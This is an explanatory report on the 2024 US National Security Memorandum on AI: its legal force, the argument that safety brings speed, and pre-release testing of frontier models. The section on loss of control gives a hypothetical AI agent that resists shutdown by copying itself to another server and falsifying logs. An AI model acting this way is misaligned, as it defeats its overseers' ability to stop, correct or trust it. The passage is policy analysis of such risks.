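# The October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI and its treatment of safety risks

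## What the memorandum is and where it came from

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on how US defense and intelligence agencies should adopt artificial intelligence and what precautions they should take. Its public text is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden wanted the agencies to start using the most capable commercial models quickly. He also told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Department of Commerce, to examine such models for dangerous capabilities before their developers release them, and he called for risk-management rules on the agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum also covers visas for engineers, permits for data centers, foreign espionage and diplomacy. President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5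 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

The memorandum mainly concerns frontier AI models, which it defines as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the usual examples. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published an early guide, *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. It notes that Biden's staff mostly passed over the narrower systems, such as face recognition, that had been the focus of defense AI policy for a decade. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a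 massive arms buildup, but acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect because the memorandum recommends no such buildup.

### A president's instruction to his own agencies

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. For several decades, presidents usually classified such directives at the highest level, and the public could read them only many years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Broadcasts His National Security Directives*. Presidents also tend to rename the series. The directives were called Presidential Policy Directives under Barack Obama, National Security Presidential Memoranda under Donald Trump, and National Security Memoranda under Joe Biden, according to the Federation's *National Security and LGBTQI+ Rights*.

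*Overlooked Orders* (Galvin, 2024) reviewed the available national security directives and found that presidents have increasingly used them to shape domestic and economic policy. Biden also used NSM-25 this way. He directed the National Science Foundation to distribute computing power among universities and nonprofits, and the office of the White House Chief of Staff to coordinate faster permitting for AI infrastructure.

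The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* concluded in 2000 that a directive has the same substantive legal effect as an executive order. Unless the document specifies otherwise, both remain in effect after a change of administration until a president acts again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, such instruments direct officials and agencies, and executive orders usually affect private individuals only indirectly.

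NSM-25 binds agencies. Its rules on the government's own use of AI apply to "covered agencies", which are the intelligence agencies, plus any other agency when it uses AI as a component of a national security system. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, is exempt. The memorandum also assigns tasks to other departments, including Commerce and Energy, whether or not they are running a national security system that uses AI.

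NSM-25 imposes no duties on companies. They may decline to submit a model for testing, and the testing instructions are "subject to private sector cooperation". Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued a year earlier, went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defense, to have Commerce require reports from developers of the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to report their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests.

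Its last section also provides that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A person harmed by an agency that ignored the rules could not sue under NSM-25 alone, though other laws would still apply. The checks are internal, with agency heads reporting to the president through the national security adviser. Carrying out the memorandum also depends on funding from Congress.

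A president can withdraw a predecessor's memorandum with a signature, and Biden had 88 days left in office when he signed this one. Only two of the deadlines in the public text fell within that time: agencies had 30 days to form a working group on procurement and 45 days to form a coordination group of Chief AI Officers. The next tasks were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration, and the safety testing tasks were due later still. Most of the work therefore depended on Biden's successor.

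Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The revocation did not by itself end NSM-25, a separate presidential act. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required senior White House officials to review every action taken under the revoked order. NSM-25 was clearly such an action, but it remained in force until it was replaced in June 2026.

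### The gap that NSM-25 filled

The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.8, he directed his national security adviser and his deputy chief of staff for policy to run an interagency process and submit a proposed memorandum within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. He signed the final text about three months after that deadline.

Section 4.8 also required the memorandum, at a minimum, to guide defense and intelligence agencies in the continued adoption of AI, with specific risk-management practices for uses that may affect the rights or safety of people in the United States and, "in appropriate contexts", of others. It also had to address how adversaries might use AI against the United States and its allies. Neither clause mentions testing commercial models before release. NSM-25 refers to the safety tasks assigned elsewhere in section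 4 of the order for that part.

A separate memorandum was necessary because the civilian rules excluded AI that works as a component of a national security system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued those rules on 28 March 2024 in M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), signed by its director, Shalanda Young. M-24-10 required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers and to follow minimum practices wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety.

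According to the law firm Covington, that term covers information systems used for intelligence, military command, codebreaking and similar work related to national security, equipment integral to weapons, and carrying out military or intelligence missions generally. It also covers systems classified in the interest of defense or foreign policy.

Commenters on the draft of M-24-10 warned that an agency might shield policing or immigration tools from the rules by putting a national security label on systems with only a trivial security purpose. Some asked OMB to cover systems that serve both civilian and intelligence agencies. Others wanted no exemption at all for the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies.

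OMB turned them down, mostly on legal grounds. Its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) says that section 10.1(i) of Executive Order 14110 expressly reserved national security systems for the coming memorandum. It adds that the Advancing American AI Act, one of the statutes behind M-24-10, places no requirements on the intelligence agencies and exempts the Department of Defense from its inventory of AI uses. Federal law also limits the grounds on which an agency can label something a national security system.

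This explains well what OMB was allowed to do, but it is a weaker answer to the commenters, because the main obstacle was an instruction from the same president whose policy they were trying to change, and section 10.1(i) gives no reason for setting the limit there. The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed M-24-10 as an important step but objected that its exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut the memorandum's protections".

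For nearly seven months, from March to October 2024, civilian agencies had a common set of rules for AI, but national security systems did not. Some existing policies did apply to these systems, and Young listed several in a footnote, including the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, a set of ethics principles for the intelligence agencies, and a directive on autonomous weapons.

### The weapons directive and the testing institute

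The weapons policy in that footnote is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023. It mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Biden's staff did not change it in October 2024. CSIS noted that the rules issued alongside NSM-25 defer to the directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

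The AI Safety Institute was much newer. The Commerce Department had announced it in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. By October 2024, under its director Elizabeth Kelly, it was focused on advanced models and had a modest record. In July, NIST had published draft guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. In August, according to Covington, the institute signed agreements with two US companies for access to their major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to give developers feedback.

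Before NSM-25, no presidential document defined the US AI Safety Institute's place in national security policy. A senior official told reporters that the memorandum "serves as a formal charter" for the institute. That description is fair, but a president can issue or revoke such a charter alone. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

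### The layout, and the part nobody outside can read

NSM-25 has eight sections. The first states the policy, and the second sets three objectives: the United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; the government should harness powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and it should continue building a stable international framework for governing the technology. Sections 3, 4 and 5 cover these objectives in order and contain most of the instructions. Safety testing of frontier models is in section 3, alongside the measures on talent, computing power and espionage, because the memorandum treats it as part of American leadership in AI. Risk management for the agencies' own systems is in section 4, with hiring and procurement. The remaining sections cover coordination and reporting, definitions, and the general provisions that rule out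 lawsuits.

Two other documents belong with the memorandum. The public one is the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security", or AI Framework, which came out the same day and contains the detailed rules on what agencies may and may not do with AI. It is the national security counterpart to M-24-10 and applies to all AI in national security systems, including older kinds. The White House kept it separate partly so that officials could amend it more easily.

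The memorandum also has a classified annex. The public text describes the annex only as addressing "additional sensitive national security issues", including ways to counter adversaries' use of AI. A later clause requires agencies to report each year on their work on the taskings in every section, "including this memorandum's classified annex", so the annex evidently contains orders as well as background.

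This limits any outside judgment of NSM-25. Readers can see what Biden ordered publicly, but where the public text does not mention a danger, they cannot tell whether the drafters overlooked it, decided against acting, or addressed it in the annex. The problem is greatest for dangers that officials would want to discuss in secret anyway, which could well include AI systems escaping human control.

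### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily correct or stop them. For example, an agency might assign an AI agent to keep a computer network running. If an operator tries to shut down the agent, it might treat the shutdown as a failure of its task, copy itself to another server, and falsify the logs so that nobody notices.

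Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system that is doing what they want. For example, a man with no training in chemistry might ask a model how to make a nerve agent and get working instructions.

In an ordinary malfunction, nobody intends harm and the system does not resist correction. For example, an image-recognition tool might label a row of grain trucks as missile launchers because its training pictures contained few farm vehicles. People could be killed if an officer acts on that label, but once analysts spot the mistake, they can withdraw the tool and fix it.

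These categories overlap. A malfunction can become a loss of control if the system acts faster than anyone can intervene, and a thief who releases a stolen model has misused it even if he cannot regain control of it. The distinction still matters because the precautions differ. To prevent misuse, testers find out what a model could help a person do, and developers restrict access or train the model to refuse. To prevent malfunctions, agencies test a tool under realistic conditions and train its operators. Neither approach helps much with a system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards.

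The White House memorandum sorts the risks somewhat differently. It defines AI safety as the means of reducing harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". "Unintended behavior" is broad enough to cover both the agent that copies itself and the grain trucks.

NSM-25 brings in more specific language by adopting the definitions in Executive Order 14110. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. It gives three examples of such risk: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example could describe a model evading its operators or a person using a model to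 evade the authorities.

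## The Biden administration's case: safety rules as a means to faster adoption

On the morning NSM-25 came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained it to officers, diplomats and intelligence officials at the National Defense University in Washington. His main worry in the speech, published by the White House as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), was that the United States had the best AI in the world but might lose its advantage because its own agencies were slow to use it. Most of the memorandum's orders respond to that worry. Sullivan also argued that safety rules would help the agencies adopt AI faster, but he offered much less support for this claim.

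### Why the administration was in a hurry

The administration expected frontier AI to change intelligence work and warfare, but it did not claim to know how soon. Biden's memorandum attributed recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient chips, heavy private investment and larger training datasets, and said these drivers "show little sign of abating". Sullivan used protein folding to illustrate the pace of progress. By 2018, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of laboratory work. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. He asked his audience to imagine the same pace in rocketry or stealth.

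Sullivan had asked scientists and company heads how AI would progress, and they disagreed. Some expected it to keep improving exponentially and transform the world within the decade. Others thought progress had slowed or soon would, and that the useful work was in applying existing systems. He wanted a policy that covered both cases. The argument for adoption holds under either forecast. If progress continues, slow agencies fall further behind, and if it stalls, competition will mostly be over putting existing models to use.

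Private companies had also built frontier AI largely without government money. Biden recalled at the start of the memorandum that US national security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. In *International AI Policy* (2024), a public CSIS interview that December, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said that when the Pentagon paid for a new technology, officials came to understand it and could shape it. With frontier AI, he said, "we have very little control over what companies put out". He was glad that private industry was paying, but this left agencies to absorb a product they had not commissioned and often did not understand well.

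The comparison with NSC-68, the 1950 strategy paper, also fits less well here. Buchanan declined to put the memorandum in that category, though he considered AI comparable to the technologies those early Cold War papers addressed. NSC-68 called for a buildup that the government would fund and direct, whereas Biden was relying on companies whose spending he did not control. When Gregory Allen of CSIS, who was interviewing Buchanan, said that some of the largest AI providers planned $300 billion in capital spending for 2025, Buchanan answered, "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?" The comparison works better as a measure of ambition, which is how CSIS mainly used it, because Biden's staff wanted one document that would set out a whole strategy toward a new technology.

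Biden warned that America's competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government help. Sullivan added that a country with weaker models could still gain the advantage if it put them to use sooner. He said the United States could have "the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field".

In the public text, Biden wrote of "strategic competitors" and "foreign states" without naming China, but his officials did name it. The day before the release, on a call with reporters that the White House published as *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), one official named China as a rival and a possible source of strategic surprise. Sullivan spoke of competition with Huawei, Chinese surveillance and censorship, and the talks on AI risk that the two governments had held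 in Geneva in May. CSIS still judged that most of the memorandum is about outcompeting China. China may well appear by name in the classified annex, which is mainly about adversaries, according to an official on the press call.

### What Biden ordered

The first group of orders concerns AI talent. Biden declared it a national security priority to help highly skilled noncitizens in AI enter the country and work there lawfully. He told the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use "all available legal authorities" to bring them in, subject to vetting. His national security adviser had 90 days to gather the agencies and look for ways to process visas faster for people who work with sensitive technologies, including by narrowing the criteria for further security review. The White House's economists had 180 days to study the market for AI talent.

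Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the memorandum almost line by line in *Noteworthy* (2024). Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, called barriers to skilled immigration the country's "biggest own-goal" in the AI competition. His colleague Constanza Vidal Bustamante was more wary, noting that Biden had given specific orders on recruiting foreigners but mentioned training Americans only in passing. She expected opposition from both parties and pointed out that he had left "appropriate vetting" undefined. Sullivan also wanted more green cards for science and engineering graduates, but he had to ask Congress for those.

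Biden also told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to consider the needs of large-scale AI whenever they plan or renovate computing facilities. The Department of Energy had 180 days to start a pilot project on training and running frontier-scale models with "federated" resources, meaning data and AI systems that work together while staying in separate places.

Electricity was the harder problem. Sullivan said the country needed to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. CSIS compared this with a total US generating capacity of 1,250 gigawatts and estimated that AI might account for up to a quarter of the country's electricity consumption. Biden could not order an expansion on that scale because Congress controls federal funding and state and local governments make many of the rules on construction. He therefore told the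 White House Chief of Staff's office only to "coordinate" faster permitting.

Allen asked Buchanan why the data centers could not simply go to Canada or the United Arab Emirates. Buchanan did not object to some being abroad, but he said the country had come to regret sending chip manufacturing overseas. Janet Egan of CNAS wrote that delays over permits and power in the United States had already encouraged investment in data centers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and that companies might end up training more of their advanced models abroad.

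The orders against foreign spying rest on an observation Bill Drexel of CNAS made in his notes, that a frontier model is extremely expensive to build but easy to copy and steal. Biden gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. He also told the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training techniques, model weights or similar secrets. Egan welcomed the breadth of these orders and doubted that data center operators could fend off a capable state's hackers without help from the security agencies.

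The administration's summaries were stronger than its published orders on this subject. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), the memorandum makes spying on competitors' operations against American AI companies a top-tier intelligence priority, and Sullivan told his audience the same. In the public text, Biden only ordered his staff and the Director of National Intelligence to review the intelligence priorities and recommend changes within 90 days. The stronger order may be in the classified annex, or officials may have been describing the outcome they expected from the review.

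Section 4.1(e) of the memorandum, on procurement, gave a working group led by the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence until 22 May 2025 to recommend changes in the federal purchasing rules to the council that maintains them. Biden wanted agencies to buy AI faster while keeping checks on safety, and to have objective measures of how safe a system is. He also wanted companies without experienced contracting teams to have a real chance of winning contracts, and agencies to give priority to bidders' technical ability. The council then had only to "consider proposing amendments", so the memorandum itself changed no purchasing rules. A parallel order told agencies to revise their hiring policies and speed up security clearances for people with AI skills. CSIS credited the White House with picking the right problems, but noted that the problems had been well known for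 years and that agencies had struggled to fix them.

Biden also wanted agencies to share systems. Sullivan explained that a general-purpose model can do the work of many specialized tools but costs far more to train and run, so it makes little sense for every agency to pay for its own. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence were to write guidance that would let several agencies develop, buy and use the same models, with controls on sensitive data. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology program at CNAS, warned that common technical standards could lock the government into particular models and developers. Sharing also makes testing more important, since a flaw in a common model reaches every agency that relies on it.

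Finally, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 150 days to study which allies the United States could develop and use AI with. Noah Greene of CNAS expected difficulties, because regulations still stopped the government from sharing some AI systems with close allies, and joint weapons projects tend to take a long time.

### How safety is supposed to bring speed

Sullivan gave the officers two reasons to care about safety. The first was commercial and diplomatic. The United States could not lead the world in AI if people did not trust its systems. The second, which he called "a little bit counterintuitive", was that testing AI systems and setting standards for their use would help agencies adopt them faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said. Officials who doubt that a system is safe or reliable are slower to experiment with it and adopt it. The AI Safety Institute's testing of frontier models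 was meant to help reduce that doubt.

An official said on the press call that when policy is unclear about what agencies may legally do with AI, "we are likely to see less experimentation and less adoption". By that reasoning, even the memorandum's outright bans would help adoption, because they would show officials where the limits were.

CSIS applied this argument to individual employees, who in a large bureaucracy worry that they may damage their careers by breaking a regulation they have never heard of. CSIS said Sullivan had left out this mechanism, which is true of his speech, although the official on the press call came close to describing it. For example, an intelligence analyst might want a language model to summarize thousands of intercepted messages but might not know whether privacy rules forbid it. Asking the lawyers could take months, and going ahead could end her career, so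 she keeps reading the messages herself. With a published list of banned uses and a known route for approving risky ones, she would know whether she could use the model or how to seek approval.

Buchanan told Allen in their interview that "you can go faster when you go safer". He was answering a panelist who thought that Executive Order 14110 and the memorandum read as if two different administrations had written them. Buchanan replied that the same people wrote both, and that the documents seem to conflict only if one believes safety slows technology down. He and Sullivan both cited the railroads as an example. Buchanan said early trains crashed often until the companies and the government agreed on safety standards, and then trains ran faster and more safely.

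### Whether the argument holds

The railroad comparison only partly supports the two men's argument. Good brakes let a driver go faster because he knows he can still stop. Some AI safeguards may work the same way. For example, a reliable method of catching a model's false statements would let an analyst use the model for work she would otherwise do by hand. But many of the memorandum's rules are more like an inspection before departure. An inspection may be worth having, and may lead passengers to travel more, but it does not make that day's train arrive sooner.

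Sullivan's argument also assumes that agencies hold back mainly because they are unsure. If they hold back for some other reason, reassurance will not lead them to adopt AI faster. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the military had many more uses for generative AI, but that licensing it took too long and too few service members had seen what it could do. Better training would help familiarize service members with the technology. To speed up the licensing paperwork, technology companies wanted the Pentagon to revise its policies.

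Some hesitation is also justified. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that security agencies have "an understandably low tolerance" for the failings of current models, which still had serious reliability problems and would be prime targets for attack. Sam Bresnick of CSET added that the military uses of frontier models had "largely yet to be proven". An agency that waits for these reasons may understand the technology well, and testing could make it more cautious. If an evaluation resolves the uncertainty by finding that a model invents facts in one report out of twenty, a sensible commander will keep the model away from targeting.

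In that case, safety work rightly slows adoption. It is harder to justify the delay when an office already trusts a tool and knows that its use is lawful, because extra tests and documents take time and the office learns little from them. Frequent updates make the problem worse. Sullivan himself said that an AI application could look fundamentally different six weeks later, and he wanted agencies to start using new systems just after companies developed them. If every new version needs a fresh assessment, agencies will always lag behind the latest one.

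Biden's own orders show that his staff knew safety rules could slow adoption. He told agencies to create waivers from the risk-management rules so that they could balance the rules against the need to use AI in critical missions. Nobody would need such a waiver if the rules always sped up the work. He also told agencies to speed up accreditation, the formal approval a system needs before it can run on a national security network. When a reporter on the press call asked about the high error rates of commercial models, the first safeguard an official mentioned was accreditation. So the administration relied on accreditation to keep bad systems out but also treated it as a source of delay for good ones, and the slogan that safety brings speed leaves out that delay.

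The evidence from actual military use is limited. Probasco's example of success was the Maven Smart System, which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used to improve how it directs artillery. She credited close partnerships with technology companies, and her account does not show whether clear rules helped or hindered. The official on the press call said the administration had "seen" unclear policy hold back adoption. This is some evidence, because it comes from inside the government, but the official gave reporters no example.

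Industry mostly liked the policy. Chris Hatter, the security chief of the software company Qwiet.ai, said the United States might fall behind without such a policy, according to an Associated Press report that SecurityWeek published as *New Rules for US National Security Agencies Balance AI's Promise*. Companies that hope to sell to the government have good reason to want its rules settled, which makes their support believable, but they also stand to gain from any policy that tells agencies to buy more AI.

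No one in this debate offered a firm measurement of how far behind the agencies were. Scharre wrote that if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector, then the American lead "doesn't amount to much". The logic is sound, but he presented both figures as hypotheticals and gave no data for either.

Buchanan returned to the subject in late 2025, after leaving office, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He feared a repeat of the history of the tank, which the British and French invented during the First World War but the Germans used far more effectively at the start of the Second. By his account, the British and French failed because they did not know what to do with the tank, so the example is a good argument for taking adoption seriously but has little to do with safety rules. Buchanan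 also conceded that defense and intelligence agencies could reasonably go "a little bit slower" than a startup, because lives depend on their work. This position is more modest and more convincing than the one he defended in December 2024.

The administration's argument is strongest where a rule answers a question officials would otherwise have to guess at. The analyst with the intercepted messages benefits from a clear list, and once the list exists, following it takes her almost no effort. The argument is much weaker for rules that demand new work on every system, because the gain in confidence has to outweigh the delay, and whether it does will vary by system. The Trump administration later charged that the memorandum had slowed adoption.

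### Money, staff and the next president

The delay a safety rule causes also depends on how many people are available to carry it out. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks due in the coming year for which the AI Safety Institute had full or partial responsibility. They included testing models, developing benchmarks and judging whether safeguards work, all of which need scarce technical experts. He wrote that the institute "lacks significant funding and staff" and found it unclear how it would divide the work with agencies such as the National Security Agency. If the institute's testing work grows faster than its staff, the agencies waiting for its results will get the confidence Sullivan promised them late or not at all.

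Sullivan acknowledged that federal funding for research outside defense had fallen significantly that fiscal year, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year. He reported strong signs of support from both parties in Congress. Chilukuri was less confident, noting that research investment, immigration reform and the modernization of the security agencies usually need action from Congress, whereas a president can restrict chip exports much more easily. He thought that agencies that often resist reform would change only under "a sustained push from the very top over many years", and he urged the next administration to provide it.

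## The testing of frontier models before release

Most of the AI Safety Institute's new work came from section 3.3 of the memorandum. Biden chose the institute to lead testing and assigned tests that require classified information to other agencies.

### Who tests for what

The memorandum makes the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary safety testing, both before and after a model's release. It also requires the Department of Commerce, acting through the institute, to build a lasting capability to lead unclassified pre-release tests on behalf of the whole government. These tests cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", which is roughly what a model can do without a person directing each step. Where appropriate, they also cover risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment.

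When introducing this part of the memorandum, an official called the document the institute's "formal charter." It gave the institute a list of duties and a line of reporting to the president, but no budget or basis in statute. In March 2025, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* still described the institute as established on a temporary basis and urged Congress to authorize it by law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried to do that in 2024 through an appropriations bill.

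Biden asked for at least two frontier models to be tested in the first round. The testers were to examine whether a model could help with offensive hacking, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. The last two concern what a system does by itself as well as what people do with it.

The memorandum's target of testing two models was low. The government technology publications FedScoop and MeriTalk pointed out that the AI Safety Institute had already signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The memorandum added a deadline and turned an arrangement between the institute and two companies into a continuing duty of the government.

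Biden ordered classified tests in addition to unclassified ones because testers need secret information to assess some risks. For example, a tester can't judge whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon without knowing the right answer, and much of that information is secret by law.

The memorandum gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive hacking if someone misused it. The agency was in charge of this work and had only to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, although CSIS lists the testing among the institute's tasks.

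The Department of Energy leads on nuclear and radiological risk. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The department maintains the country's warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), so it already employs people who can recognize a dangerous answer. Biden told it to set up facilities for classified and unclassified tests. The facilities would have automated tests, which the department would update regularly, and an interface for red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. The department also needed technical and legal arrangements for moving a company's model into these facilities quickly and securely.

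The Department of Energy had to complete its initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it at a suitable level of classification. The NNSA would test the model largely as the company supplied it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material). Testing after fine-tuning matters because a developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the refusals through further training.

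Classified testing for chemical and biological risks was less advanced. Biden asked the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the institute for a roadmap within 210 days, and Energy for a pilot project within 270. The roadmap had to consider how to keep such tests from looking like weapons development. This is difficult because a government laboratory that checks whether a model's recipe for a toxin works may have to make some of the toxin, and a foreign government may not believe that it was made for testing.

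Other biological tasks concern laboratories and journals more than chatbots. For example, several departments were to support tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and the National Science Foundation was to bring together universities and scientific publishers to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models.

The table lists the dated tasks, counting from 24 October 2024.

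| Task | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Develop rapid classified tests of offensive cyber capabilities | NSA | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risk | Energy, mainly through the NNSA | 120 days |
| Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | AI Safety Institute | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | AI Safety Institute | 180 days |
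| Develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning | AI Safety Institute | 180 days |
| Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | Energy | 180 days, and within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model |
| Seek to convene universities and publishers on biological and chemical models | National Science Foundation | 180 days |
| Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
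| Support the use of AI and supercomputers for biosafety | Defense, Health, Energy, Homeland Security and others | 240 days (21 June 2025) |
| Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
| Report to the president on safety assessments | AI Safety Institute | 270 days, then at least yearly |
| Report to the president on nuclear and radiological evaluations | Energy | 270 days, then at least yearly |
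| Write guidance on computational biological and chemical research | White House science, security and pandemic offices | 540 days (17 April 2026) |
| Share the results of safety tests with the institute | Every agency that conducts or funds such tests | 30 days after completing each test |

Besides covering measurement, the institute's guidance for developers had to explain how to prevent malicious use, how to check that safeguards work, and how to manage risk from before a model's development through its release. It also had to address smaller-scale harms, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others.

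### From a test result to the White House

Suppose a company gives the institute access to an unreleased model, and the testers find that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The institute tells the company what it found and suggests fixes. It also informs the president's national security adviser and, as appropriate, other agencies. The company then decides what to do. It might train the model to refuse such requests, limit who can use it, postpone its release, or release it unchanged.

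If the NSA finds a danger, it must share the result with the institute within 30 days of completing the test, as far as classification rules allow. When any agency determines that a powerful model could be used to harm public safety "significantly", the institute is the main channel for telling the developer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that wrote favorably about the memorandum, listed this role among the institute's notable new responsibilities. Without a single channel, a developer might get conflicting advice from several departments.

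Once a year, the institute has to send the president a broader report that summarizes the assessments it conducted or that others shared with it, states whether it thought any fixes were necessary, and describes how well they worked. The Department of Energy reports separately on nuclear and radiological risk and recommends whether corrective action is needed. Both also have to assess whether their own testing methods are adequate, which was a sensible requirement when the methods were so new.

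The timing is a weakness, because an agency could complete a test a week before a model's release, pass on the result three weeks after the release, and still meet the 30-day deadline. Biden's instruction to the institute mentions "any appropriate mitigations prior to deployment", but it is unclear whether the institute must give its feedback before release or only discuss fixes that the company could make by then. Secrecy could also make faults harder to fix, since a developer's engineers may lack the security clearances to learn exactly what the NSA or the NNSA found.

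Biden did not require anyone to publish test results either. According to Brookings, the institute still published evaluations of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before the end of 2024.

### What the government could not do

Every test of a private model before release depends on the company's consent. The memorandum required the institute only to "pursue" tests of two models, so it would have complied by asking, even if the companies had refused. The Department of Energy's 30-day period begins only when the NNSA has the model.

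Open-weight models are a partial exception. Anyone can download the weights once a developer has put them online, and Biden expected the NNSA to test these models alongside proprietary ones. But the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, and a warning at that stage comes too late to prevent the release.

The memorandum gives no agency the power to delay or block a model's release, whatever the test results. When the Department of Energy recommends corrective action, nobody is required to carry it out. The memorandum also sets no threshold for what counts as a dangerous result. The only guide to when an agency should warn of a threat to public safety is the word "significantly", which the memorandum does not define.

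The agreements with the two companies do not obviously fill these gaps. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* noted that the full texts were not public. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, did not define which findings would warrant action or specify consequences for a company that disregarded the results.

On the press call before the memorandum's release, a reporter asked whether the administration would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, so that they would not depend on the whims of chief executives. According to the White House transcript, an official replied that talks with Congress on various proposals were continuing, and that the memorandum was mainly about commitments the government could make itself. The official described the memorandum accurately, but the reply did not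 resolve the reporter's concern.

Under Executive Order 14110, a large developer that refused testing by the institute still had to give the federal government the results of its own safety tests. Trump called that requirement overly burdensome, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. It ended when he revoked the order, a month before the first testing deadline.

### Why the institute does not judge the government's own systems

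Under section 3.3(d), the institute does not evaluate AI systems for the government's own national security use. The agency that wants to use a system is responsible for evaluating it under the rules in section 4.2(e) and the AI Framework. Agencies may also test a model before its release when they are deciding whether to buy it.

Biden gave no reason for the exclusion. One possible reason is that the agency knows more than a civilian standards body about the mission, the data and the consequences of a mistake, which determine whether a model is good enough for a task such as sorting satellite images. The separation may also help the institute work with companies, because a developer that submits a model for safety testing does not have to worry that the same testers will decide whether the Pentagon buys it.

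Tests for dangerous capabilities can be run separately from tests of fitness for use, so an intelligence agency could adopt a model without asking the institute what it had found. Agencies must share the results of their safety tests with the institute, but whether a test run for a purchase counts as a safety test is open to interpretation.

The exclusion also weakens Sullivan's argument that testing would give agencies the confidence to adopt AI. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen gives an analyst almost no information about how often it will invent a fact in her report. Administration officials blurred this difference when they answered the press-call question about error rates. According to the White House transcript, they mentioned accreditation, the institute's work and the classified testing by Energy and the intelligence agencies. But section 3.3 directs the classified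 tests at hacking, weapons and radioactive material. The institute's benchmarks for science, coding and reasoning are more relevant to error rates, though an agency would still need to test the model on its own work.

### The case for a civilian tester without powers

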